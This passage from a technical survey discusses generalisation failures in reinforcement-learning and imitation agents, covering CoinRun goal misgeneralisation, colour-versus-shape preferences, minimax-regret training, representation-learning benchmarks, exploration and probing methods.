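Most scores barely differ from those on the demonstration variant. Cloning's score fell by about 0.04 on average across the eight tasks, and GAIL's by about 0.03. The largest drop was 0.12, for cloning in FindDupe. Cloning's apparent improvement in FixColour is probably noise, since its scores there varied by about 0.13 between training runs. The two sorting tasks are not very useful for testing the effect of changed dynamics, because neither method had learned them well.

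These small losses are poor evidence that the policies represent friction or motor strength. The four images a policy sees cover only about half a second, and the demonstrations did not include different physics. Feedback is a simpler explanation, because a robot that falls slightly short of a block can see the gap and keep driving. The scores depend on final positions, so a slower robot scores just as well if it finishes in time.

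The changes may also be too mild to test much. Toyer and colleagues call them subtle and give no numerical ranges in the paper. A simple check would be to replay a demonstrator's recorded actions under the altered physics. If the replay also scored well, a policy would hardly need feedback to handle the variant, let alone adaptation.

### Heavier objects and weaker robots in 2026

*RoboAda* (2026) tests robot-arm policies on LIBERO tasks with altered physics and unchanged images. In a pilot, making the objects 20 times heavier and cutting friction to a tenth had no effect on a policy's success. LIBERO's movable objects have a median weight of only 23 grams, so even a 20-fold increase leaves a typical one under half a kilogram. The main experiments therefore multiply the weights by 100 and 200. Other tests delay the robot's responses, add a load to the arm or make its joints less stiff.

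*RoboTwin-Phys* (2026) varies 13 attributes, including mass, materials and joint behaviour. A lower score doesn't necessarily come from the dynamics, because the attributes also include scene geometry and sensors, and several can change together.

In *PhyDEX* (2026), a benchmark for handling objects with different physical properties, most policies almost never succeed. The best vision-only policy averages 6% success. The real-robot tests use three printed cubes that look the same. One has uniform mass, another has a metal insert near a corner, and the third is hollow. A policy therefore has to tolerate the differences or learn about each cube by moving it.

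The paper suggests that current policies need a better way to infer properties such as mass and friction. Success rose steadily as the researchers reduced the random variation in the benchmark, but this would also happen if the policies lacked the skill to handle unusual objects. Giving a policy the true values, as Prasanna and colleagues did with motor strength, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

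## When unseen levels contain the same shortcut as the training levels

Changing a robot's motors can reveal that its policy relied on the training physics. Similarly, held-out levels can reveal that a policy relies on a particular feature, but only if the generator varies that feature. In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that always heads right will collect it on new levels as reliably as an agent that looks for it.

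### Why more levels don't help

Suppose that policy A goes to the coin and policy B goes to the right-hand end, and that both avoid obstacles equally well. They take the same actions in every situation that a standard level can produce. If J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π on level c, then

J(A, c) = J(B, c) for every level c that the generator can produce

The two policies then have the same average return on any set of levels, whether 100 levels or all of the roughly four billion seeds, so their generalisation gaps are also equal. A larger test set normally gives a more precise estimate of the difference between two policies, but here that difference is exactly zero, so testing on more held-out levels cannot distinguish them.

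Training can't separate them either, since both policies earn the same reward on every training level. Which one an algorithm learns depends on the network, the training method and luck. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a level where they act differently, such as one with the coin halfway along. MAGICAL's demonstrations are similarly ambiguous, but in CoinRun the ambiguity remains even though the agent receives a correct reward.

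Even if the generator produces some levels on which the policies behave differently, a test can easily miss the difference. Suppose that 1% of levels have the coin somewhere else and that policy B fails on all of these. The chance that 100 random test levels include none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, B would complete about 1 percentage point fewer levels than A. If A completes 95%, the standard error of its score on 100 levels is about 2.2 points, so a difference of 1 point would be too small to detect reliably.

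### Moving the coin

Standard CoinRun always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 such levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in random, reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

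The agents ran past the coin because its position varied too little in training, not because they had too few levels. They trained on 100,000 levels, ten times the number that Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the generalisation gap in their hardest cases. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further.

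Moving the coin does not show whether an agent has learned to head right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities by letting agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

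### Goal misgeneralisation and loss of capability

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the changed environment but gets a low return because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one the reward function defines. An agent that loses its capability no longer does anything useful, and may get stuck or die at the first obstacle. Both failures can give a return of zero in CoinRun, so to tell them apart a researcher has to look at where the agent went.

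Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum gives the probability that something pursuing one of the possible goals, R, would take this path. The second gives the probability that something following one of the fixed rules, d, for reacting to observations would take it. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule is in advance. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its return is low and the first probability is higher than the second on average.

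Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was pursuing a goal when the paths went directly to the goal's old position, and 7% when they wandered randomly until they met a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and choosing sensible weights for every possible goal is hard. Researchers therefore usually judge from an agent's behaviour whether it has kept its skills.

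### Cheese, keys and a yellow gem

In a second experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a small area around the corner. As they enlarged this area, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

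The keys-and-chests task shows that a shortcut needn't match the true goal perfectly. An agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys they had already collected.

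In the last maze experiment, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, a count that excludes episodes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this preference by training over 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They first noticed that shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agents might have chosen the gem partly because it was visible more often. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects to remove this difference and used small mazes without dead ends. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem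 to the red line.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the same 100 agents with a green line, however, many preferred the line to the gem. The researchers explain this by the fact that images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but has trouble detecting a red line. With a green line it can detect both objects, and it probably chooses the line for its familiar shape. An apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore depend on which channel the agent happened to use.

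That choice varied with the random seed for training, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Among another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, about as many preferred a red line to a green one as preferred green to red. Yet most agents in these experiments navigated similarly well. Testing them on more held-out mazes with yellow lines would have shown little about which object each agent would choose.

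### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the percentage of coins it collects is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the moved-coin test on 50,000 levels in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping or pressing down, collected it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was looking for the coin.

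With so many levels, a difference of 3.63 percentage points can't be due to which levels happened to be chosen, but it still isn't good evidence that the agent was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survived to run into more coins. In one level, it jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

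A better baseline is how often an equally skilled agent would miss the coin if the coin did not affect its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed slightly fewer coins than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a similar check in their mazes. Agents heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible object about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of episodes was enough to count as a full preference for it.

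Armstrong and colleagues also tested a method from their company, Aligned AI, meant to find goals that fit the training rewards. It used images, but no rewards, from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals, which matched reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them by looking at two pictures. The agent trained for 100,000 more steps on such levels, with the chosen goal as its reward, and then collected 71.70% of coins. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human choice between them, collected 65.42%.

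These agents practised on levels with moved coins, so their scores aren't zero-shot. The method is also proprietary, which makes the result harder to check. But the result suggests that a small amount of information can settle the ambiguity if someone has levels in which the two goals differ.

### Did training specify the goal?

One could argue that these agents did nothing wrong, because every training level was consistent with going right as the goal, and only the designer's intention makes the coin the real one. Langosco and colleagues partly accept this. They say the training levels underspecify the reward, and that choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines.

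The objection is convincing for the gem but weaker for the coin. A reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is better, so the designer has to decide. In CoinRun, the reward function already covers the new levels, because it rewards touching the coin wherever it is. The blog post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests distinguishing a misgeneralised goal from a badly chosen reward by asking whether the training process would have rewarded the behaviour. An agent that ran past a coin in training would have earned nothing, so the reward was correct, but the training levels never put the coin where the shortcut would miss it.

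The test is useful even though we can't expect the agent to learn a distinction that never arose in training. Someone who needs a policy that finds coins has to know whether it will still find them in new positions, whatever we call the failure.

A commenter on the same post makes the opposite objection, that examples of goal misgeneralisation are failures of capability because the environment changes and the agent has no chance to learn about the change. In CoinRun, however, the agents could still cross difficult levels, and agents trained with a few randomly placed coins learned to collect them, so the task was within their abilities. The boundary between failures of goal and capability is less clear in other cases, since recognising a coin in an unfamiliar place is also a skill.

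### Training on levels that separate the goals

If a few levels with randomly placed coins can prevent the problem, a training method could search for such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the shortcut goal is also optimal for the true goal. Standard CoinRun consists almost entirely of non-distinguishing levels. In a distinguishing level, pursuing the shortcut can reduce the true reward.

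They prove that ordinary training can produce a policy that follows the shortcut if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A policy that always follows the shortcut loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best. Training could therefore stop with this policy, even if it would do terribly when most levels are distinguishing. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

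Their alternative uses regret, the best possible return on a level minus the policy's return. An adversary chooses the levels on which regret is highest, and the policy trains to reduce it:

choose π to minimise max over level distributions Λ of the average regret of π on Λ

In the simplest version of the proof, the policy can observe the whole level, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.02 of this minimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of the available levels, including the mixture used after training. If the policy ignored the cheese, the adversary could move the cheese away from the corner and raise the policy's regret.

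Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this idea in three grid worlds, where agents observed grids of true-or-false values instead of pictures. Cheese usually lay in the top left corner of a maze in the first world and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. Each chest uses one key, so an agent could open at most three chests in either kind of level.

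With ordinary training, agents followed the shortcut in the corner and keys tasks until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough, but they didn't test smaller proportions above zero. The proportion needed seems to depend on the task, and it can be higher outside visual control. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) finds that language-model agents trained to the point of calling a tool whenever an irrelevant cue appears in the prompt mostly lose this habit only once the correlation between cue and task falls below about 80%.

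The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of them avoided the shortcut when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When given the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

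That exact value is rarely available in practice, so the more realistic version estimates it from the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. In keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate made it look as though they had little left to learn from those levels. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

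The adversary can only choose from levels that the generator or the editing rules can produce. When the original set had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. On standard CoinRun, where the adversary cannot move the coin, both policies in the opening example would have the same regret on every level, so the adversary would distinguish them no better than an ordinary test. The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels it finds. A designer who uses it may not need to identify the shortcut in advance, but still has to build an environment in which the shortcut can fail.

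### Changing the agent's inputs

Other researchers try to remove shortcuts from what the agent sees. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can play well by watching the paddle and largely ignoring the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) hides every pixel that doesn't belong to an object, and reports that this can reduce such shortcuts.

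Hiding the background probably would not solve the Pong problem in general, because the paddle is an object that the agent needs to see. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes this point and proposes learning which objects cause which effects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents with object-based inputs on altered Atari games. These inputs helped mainly when the graphics changed, and the agents still relied on shortcuts when the gameplay changed.

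### Finding or predicting the shortcut

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which choose an action through a series of explicit comparisons. These policies can be simple enough to read directly, unlike a convolutional network with millions of weights. In one small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The finished tree showed that the policy had learned to solve this one layout, not to reach the goal in general.

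Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's choices from its training history. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross in generated mazes, giving some agents a second goal later in training. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between these objects.

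The prediction method represents each object as a list of features, x, and uses a matrix, S, to describe how readily agents learn to value each feature. After training on a goal object, g, from a starting value of zero, the predicted value of another object is

value(x) / value(g) = (x · SSᵀg) / (g · SSᵀg)

For example, suppose S gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, with no interaction between features. For an agent trained to find a red cross, the denominator is 2² + 1² = 5. A blue cross shares the shape and gets 4/5 of the red cross's value, while a red ring shares only the colour and gets 1/5. The agent should therefore usually choose the blue cross.

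Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour in their mazes, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. They also found that values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the choices of agents with two. However, they trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that another seed can reverse an agent's preference. The method may be better at predicting what a training procedure tends to produce than what a particular agent will do.

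An observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by watching its behaviour, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the strong assumptions this requires. The agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly, and the observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments. A simulator makes it easy to design new environments, but trained agents rarely pursue their goals optimally or generalise perfectly.

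Looking inside the network may not reveal whether it learned the shortcut either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion seems too strong, since many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, which makes raw weights hard to classify. Testing the networks on inputs where the two tasks require different behaviour might have separated them easily, just as moving the coin separates the two CoinRun policies.

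## What test scores show about learned representations

Moving the coin in CoinRun shows that an agent ignores it, but not why. The encoder may have discarded the coin, or the rest of the network may not have used it. The same uncertainty affects any claim that a training method produces representations that generalise. Researchers usually support such claims with the policy's score, which depends on much more than the encoder. Chen and colleagues tested the same representation-learning methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, Procgen and MAGICAL, which makes their study a good test case.

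### Five methods on ten tasks

Their study, known as EIRLI, adds five kinds of representation learning to imitation.

| Method | What the encoder learns to do |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | Give similar vectors to altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images |
| Temporal CPC | Give similar vectors to images eight steps apart in the same episode |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | Compress an image so that another network can reconstruct it |
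| Dynamics | Help predict the next image from the current image and action |
| Inverse dynamics | Help identify the action that led from one image to the next |

SimCLR and Temporal CPC are contrastive methods. For image i in a batch, SimCLR reduces

loss = −log( e^f(i,i) / Σ_j e^f(i,j) )

where f(i, j) is the similarity between the representation of one copy of image i and that of a copy of image j. Suppose that a batch has four images, and that the similarity is 2 for the matching copy and 0 for the other three. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If training raises the matching similarity to 4, the loss falls to 0.05. Any feature that distinguishes one image from the others can reduce the loss, whether or not it matters for the task.

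Chen and colleagues combined these methods with behavioural cloning in two ways. In pretraining, the encoder learns from the representation objective alone, and cloning then adjusts the whole network. In joint training, the network learns from both objectives at once. The baseline was cloning with augmentation and no representation learning. They also tried pretraining with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy against a discriminator.

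Three of the ten tasks came from the control suite, four from Procgen and three from MAGICAL. Testing five methods on each task gives 15 comparisons on the control suite, 20 each on Procgen's training and test levels, and 15 on MAGICAL's average scores. The table counts the comparisons that Chen and colleagues mark as significant improvements over the baseline.

| Training | Control suite | Procgen, training levels | Procgen, test levels | MAGICAL averages |
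|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, joint training | 11 of 15 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 15 |
| Cloning, pretraining | 2 of 15 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 15 |
| GAIL, pretraining | 1 of 15 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 15 |

Each comparison used a 5% significance threshold with no correction for the number of comparisons. If none of the methods had any effect, about 3.5 of the 70 comparisons in each row would pass by chance. The two Procgen gains in the first row match the number expected by chance in 40 comparisons. The 11 gains in 15 comparisons on the control suite are far too many to attribute to chance in the same way. However, the five comparisons on each task share a baseline, so if the baseline runs scored low by chance, several methods could show gains together.

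The gains on the control suite were also small. In cheetah-run, joint training raised the average return from 690 to between 716 and 724. In finger-spin, the best methods reached 755, compared with 730 for the baseline. Both were far below the 940 that cloning scored without augmentation.

Whether a method is used for pretraining or joint training can matter more than its objective. On MAGICAL's MatchRegions task, Temporal CPC averaged 0.41 with pretraining and 0.01 with joint training, while the baseline scored 0.43 in both experiments. The lower score therefore doesn't show that Temporal CPC cannot produce a usable representation for this task.

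### Why the suites gave different results

Testing on new levels or variants doesn't explain why the methods showed fewer gains on Procgen and MAGICAL than on the control tasks, which are fixed (first row of the table). If the methods had only helped policies fit their training data, the gains would have appeared in training. But even on Procgen's training levels, joint training produced just one significant gain, and on MAGICAL's demonstration variants, no method beat the baseline on any of the three tasks.

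Some training scores left little room for improvement. In CoinRun, the baseline averaged 8.1 on training levels and the demonstrator 8.7, and in MoveToRegion the baseline had a perfect score on the demonstration variant. FruitBot left plenty of room, with the baseline averaging 18.3 and the demonstrator 29.75, but joint training lowered the score with every method, to as little as 6.6 with inverse dynamics.

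Other differences between the suites must therefore matter. The control tasks had continuous actions and 250 demonstrations each. The MAGICAL policies chose among discrete actions and learned from only five human demonstrations per task, although the representation methods also used 150,000 steps of random behaviour. With pretraining, most of the gains came on MAGICAL, which makes a simple ranking of the suites even less convincing.

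Chen and colleagues suggest that one important difference between tasks is how much the background moves. They examined encoders pretrained with SimCLR using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. In finger-spin, where the background hardly changes, the encoder responded mainly to the finger and the object. In CoinRun, where the boundary between the terrain and the background moves as the character runs, the encoder responded mainly to the background. This fits SimCLR's contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to tell images apart. The shape of the background is an easy way to distinguish two CoinRun images, while coins and obstacles are smaller and less useful.

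The maps are good evidence that one objective can favour different features in different games, but they don't predict the scores very well. In finger-spin, SimCLR responded to the right objects, yet its average return was 726 with pretraining and 732 with joint training, close to the baseline's 730. In CoinRun, it responded to the background and still scored about as well as the baseline. Later training may have changed which features the policy used, or the baseline may already have learned enough about the objects.

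Imitation also differs from image classification in which visual details matter. Planes and deer look very different, so an encoder that captures the most obvious differences between images helps classify them. In MAGICAL, a change of a few degrees in the robot's heading can change the right action from left to right. When Chen and colleagues plotted a VAE's representations of seven CoinRun demonstrations, images with similar expected returns formed clusters, but images with the same action did not. They speculate that representation learning may be more useful for predicting rewards or values than for choosing actions. Their GAIL results give little support for this, because pretraining the discriminator, which acts somewhat like a reward function, rarely helped.

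### Averages that hide opposite effects

On MAGICAL's MoveToRegion task, where the robot must drive into a coloured region, SimCLR pretraining raised the average score from 0.74 to 0.82, while joint training with SimCLR left the average almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues' scores for each variant show that both averages are misleading.

| Variant | Baseline for pretraining | SimCLR, pretraining | Baseline for joint training | SimCLR, joint training |
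|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dynamics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Jitter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Layout | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The average for SimCLR pretraining is

(1.00 + 0.99 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.45 + 0.46) / 6 ≈ 0.82

The comparison includes the demonstration variant, so it isn't purely a test of generalisation. Without that variant, the scores are 0.78 and 0.69. The Dynamics and Jitter variants contribute almost nothing to the difference, because every policy in the table scored at least 0.99 on them.

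With joint training, SimCLR scored 0.28 higher than the baseline on Colour and 0.31 lower on Layout. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average showed no significant difference even though the method had changed the policy's behaviour a great deal. SimCLR would be the better choice for a room that will be repainted, but not for one that will be rearranged, where the baseline did better.

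A high score on Colour and a low score on Layout resemble the earlier result for GAIL with a fixed camera, where policies may have ignored the region and relied on its usual position. SimCLR pretraining probably did not produce such an extreme policy, because its score on the All variant was as high as on Layout and well above the baseline's. The robot apparently still found some regions after both their colour and position changed. It had become less sensitive to colour but worse at handling new positions, and a single score can't show both changes.

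Even the improvement on Colour doesn't show that representation learning was necessary. In the pretraining experiment, cloning without augmentation scored 0.84 on Colour and 0.81 on average, so turning off augmentation was enough to achieve most of the gain. In MatchRegions, where the robot has to use colour, all five pretraining methods raised the Colour score from 0.53 to between 0.66 and 0.71. But their average scores were no better than the baseline's, because scores on the Dynamics and Shape variants fell.

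### Failures that begin outside the encoder

EIRLI tests complete policies, and cloning continued to change the encoder after pretraining. A low score may therefore mean that the representation learning failed, that cloning overwrote its result, or that the policy head used a good representation badly. The two-pixel example from the discussion of fixed tasks shows how the head alone can fail. If an encoder outputs both pixels, its representation contains the exact joint angle, but a head that weights the pixels equally still stops the robot when the background reverses. Changing the head's weights would fix this without changing the encoder.

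In reinforcement learning, the critic can also affect what the encoder learns. Standard PPO agents for Procgen use one encoder for both the policy and the critic, which estimates the future reward. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with two levels of the game Ninja. Both begin with essentially the same scene, apart from the colours and background, and the right action in both is to move right. One takes a trained agent 24 steps to finish and the other takes 50. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.99, their starting values are about

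10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1

The critic can't infer a level's length from the part it sees, so it has to recognise the level, perhaps by its black or blue background. Training a shared encoder to recognise individual levels gives the policy features that it doesn't need and that may mislead it on new levels.

The paper's solution gives the policy and the critic separate networks. The policy's own training signal is too sparse and noisy to train an encoder well, so the policy network also learns to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The value of a state depends on how many steps remain, while the advantage of moving right may be similar across levels.

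The next table gives scores averaged over Procgen's sixteen games, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 100. PPG is an earlier method that separates the policy and critic for most of training but still trains the policy's encoder to predict values. DAAC uses separate networks for the policy and critic and predicts advantages.

| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
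| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |

DAAC scored lower on the training levels and higher on new ones, which fits the explanation. In a further experiment on four games, a version that kept the separate critic but also predicted values in the policy network did worse than DAAC on both training and new levels. The paper also reports that PPO agents with less accurate critics generalise better. This is weaker evidence because the agents trained on different numbers of levels, and more levels would make values harder to predict even if the critic had no effect on the policy. Cloned policies have no critic, so value prediction can't explain EIRLI's cloning results.

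#### Exploration

An agent may also fail because it never learned what to do in part of the environment. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this with an agent that has no encoder. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid and stores a separate value for each action in each square. In training, it always starts in the same corner and must reach a goal in an adjacent corner. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

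They compared two ways of exploring. One usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, Q(s, a), and sometimes a random action. The other chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in square s, and c controls the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps visiting unfamiliar squares. Both agents quickly learned the best route in training. In the test, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the other did much worse and varied widely between runs.

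The agent identifies every square perfectly, so the failure can't come from its representation. The example is extreme, however, because a table of values carries over nothing from one square to another. With a neural network, an agent might act sensibly in places it has not visited.

Jiang and colleagues also tested exploration on Procgen. Their method, EDE, trains several value estimators on one shared encoder and explores where the estimators disagree. Its median score on the full distribution of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method of the same type. The gain shows that exploration can matter in image-based games, but part of it may come from a better representation, because an agent that explores more widely also trains its encoder on more varied images.

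#### Uncertainty about a new level

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) identify another cause, which remains even if the agent explores well. They turned image classification into a game in which the agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its label until it guesses correctly, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. On the training images, the best policy gives the right label immediately. An agent trained on this game with a standard algorithm guessed the same label at every step, so if its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated the mistake.

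Suppose an agent's encoder supports three possible labels for a new image, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an episode ends after 20 guesses. The agent could use those probabilities in several ways.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always name the likeliest label | 10 |
| Guess at random, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.9 |
| Try the labels in order and eliminate wrong ones | 0.7 |

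The representation and the probabilities are the same in every row. The best random strategy guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its original probability, because this gives unlikely labels a reasonable chance. Elimination does better, but the agent must remember its earlier guesses. All three strategies could score perfectly on the training images, where the agent is certain of the answer.

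Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent's own lack of knowledge hides part of the world. Each episode takes place in one of the environments that fit the training evidence, and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent's prior assumptions about the possible environments are right, its expected return in this problem equals its expected return in the test. The best policy may therefore need to gather information or hedge, although neither was useful on the training levels.

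They say the problem "cannot be fully solved by choice of representations", which is right when the training data leave uncertainty about the new level. A better representation can still reduce that uncertainty, and an encoder that made every new image easy to classify would remove the need to hedge.

LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided. A group of policies trained without the penalty also improved on PPO, but by less than LEEP did.

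This kind of failure may help explain why some agents in the NeurIPS competition did better when they didn't always take their most probable action, a change that doesn't involve the encoder.

### Testing the encoder directly

A linear probe tests whether a representation contains a particular piece of information in an easily accessible form. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects images for which the true value s is known, such as an object's position, and fits a prediction

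ŝ = Wz + b

where z is the representation and training adjusts only W and b. If the prediction is accurate on new images, a single linear layer can recover s from z. If it is inaccurate, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that a linear layer can't extract.

The value s can be something other than a position. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the immediate reward and an expert's action, and reports that probe accuracy on these strongly correlates with later control performance. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023) probes each layer of a network for the values of actions. The targets are the returns that follow 10,000 state-action pairs, smoothed by fitting a small network to them. The probes help to decide which layers to freeze when an agent moves to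 a new task.

A successful probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the policy uses it. For example, a probe might perfectly recover the coin's position from the representation of a CoinRun agent that always runs past the coin. To test whether the policy uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the agent's action changes.

Another direct test compares two images of exactly the same state. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) does this for simulated robot tasks, with one clean image and one altered image in each pair. Its measures adjust for the size of the vectors, so an encoder can't appear steadier merely by producing smaller numbers. One simple measure of this kind is

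‖f(o′) − f(o)‖ / ‖f(o)‖

where o is the clean image, o′ is the altered one and f is the encoder. A value near zero means that the alteration barely moves the representation. An encoder that gives every image the same nonzero vector also scores zero, however, so the test needs to accompany a probe or a control task.

Retraining the policy head helps to show whether a failure comes from the encoder or the head. Suppose a policy's average return is 900 with its training colours and 100 with new ones. The researcher freezes the encoder and trains a new head with the new colours. If the return rises to 850, the encoder had kept enough information, but the original head could not use it with those colours. If the return stays near 100 but an entirely new network reaches 850, the old encoder is the more likely cause. The retrained policy's score is no longer zero-shot, because its head was trained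 with the new colours.

| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The representation contains a quantity in accessible form | Whether the policy uses it |
| Pairs of images | An alteration barely moves the representation | Whether the representation is useful |
| New head in the test setting | The encoder kept enough information to act well | Whether a head trained in the original setting would transfer |
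| Frozen encoder, new head in the training setting | The unchanged representation can support the task | Whether a low score under a shift comes from the encoder or the head |

*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) compares encoders that represent objects separately with encoders that use other kinds of features. It freezes every encoder, which keeps policy training from changing the representations, and tests the policies with distracting objects, new lighting and new textures. But each policy also has a head trained on the original scenes, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the encoder's effect.

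### Can probes predict control?

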